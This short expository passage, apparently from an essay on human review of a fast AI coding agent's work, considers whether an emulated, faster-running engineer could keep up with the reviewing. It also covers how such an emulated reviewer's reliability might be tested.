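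Speeding up the thinking itself would get around the limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have written about minds that work like human ones but run much faster, such as detailed computer emulations of a brain. If the engineer's mind ran five times as fast, and she received the text at a matching speed, she would finish the 10.4-hour review in about two hours. She would also have five days' worth of thinking and rest in every 24 hours. That is enough for five careful two-hour sessions, so she could almost keep up with the agent.

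This doesn't support Musk's claim, because the gain comes from a faster mind, not a better connection to the existing one. If the agent's output doubled every year, it would also outgrow a fivefold gain in a little over two years. However, an emulated engineer could run even faster on better computers or work alongside copies of herself.

Nobody can emulate a human brain yet. If someone could, the shop would need to know that the copy reviewed as well as the original before letting it approve refunds. The engineer could test the copy by reviewing some of the same pull requests herself and comparing the faults each found, which would take her ten hours each time.
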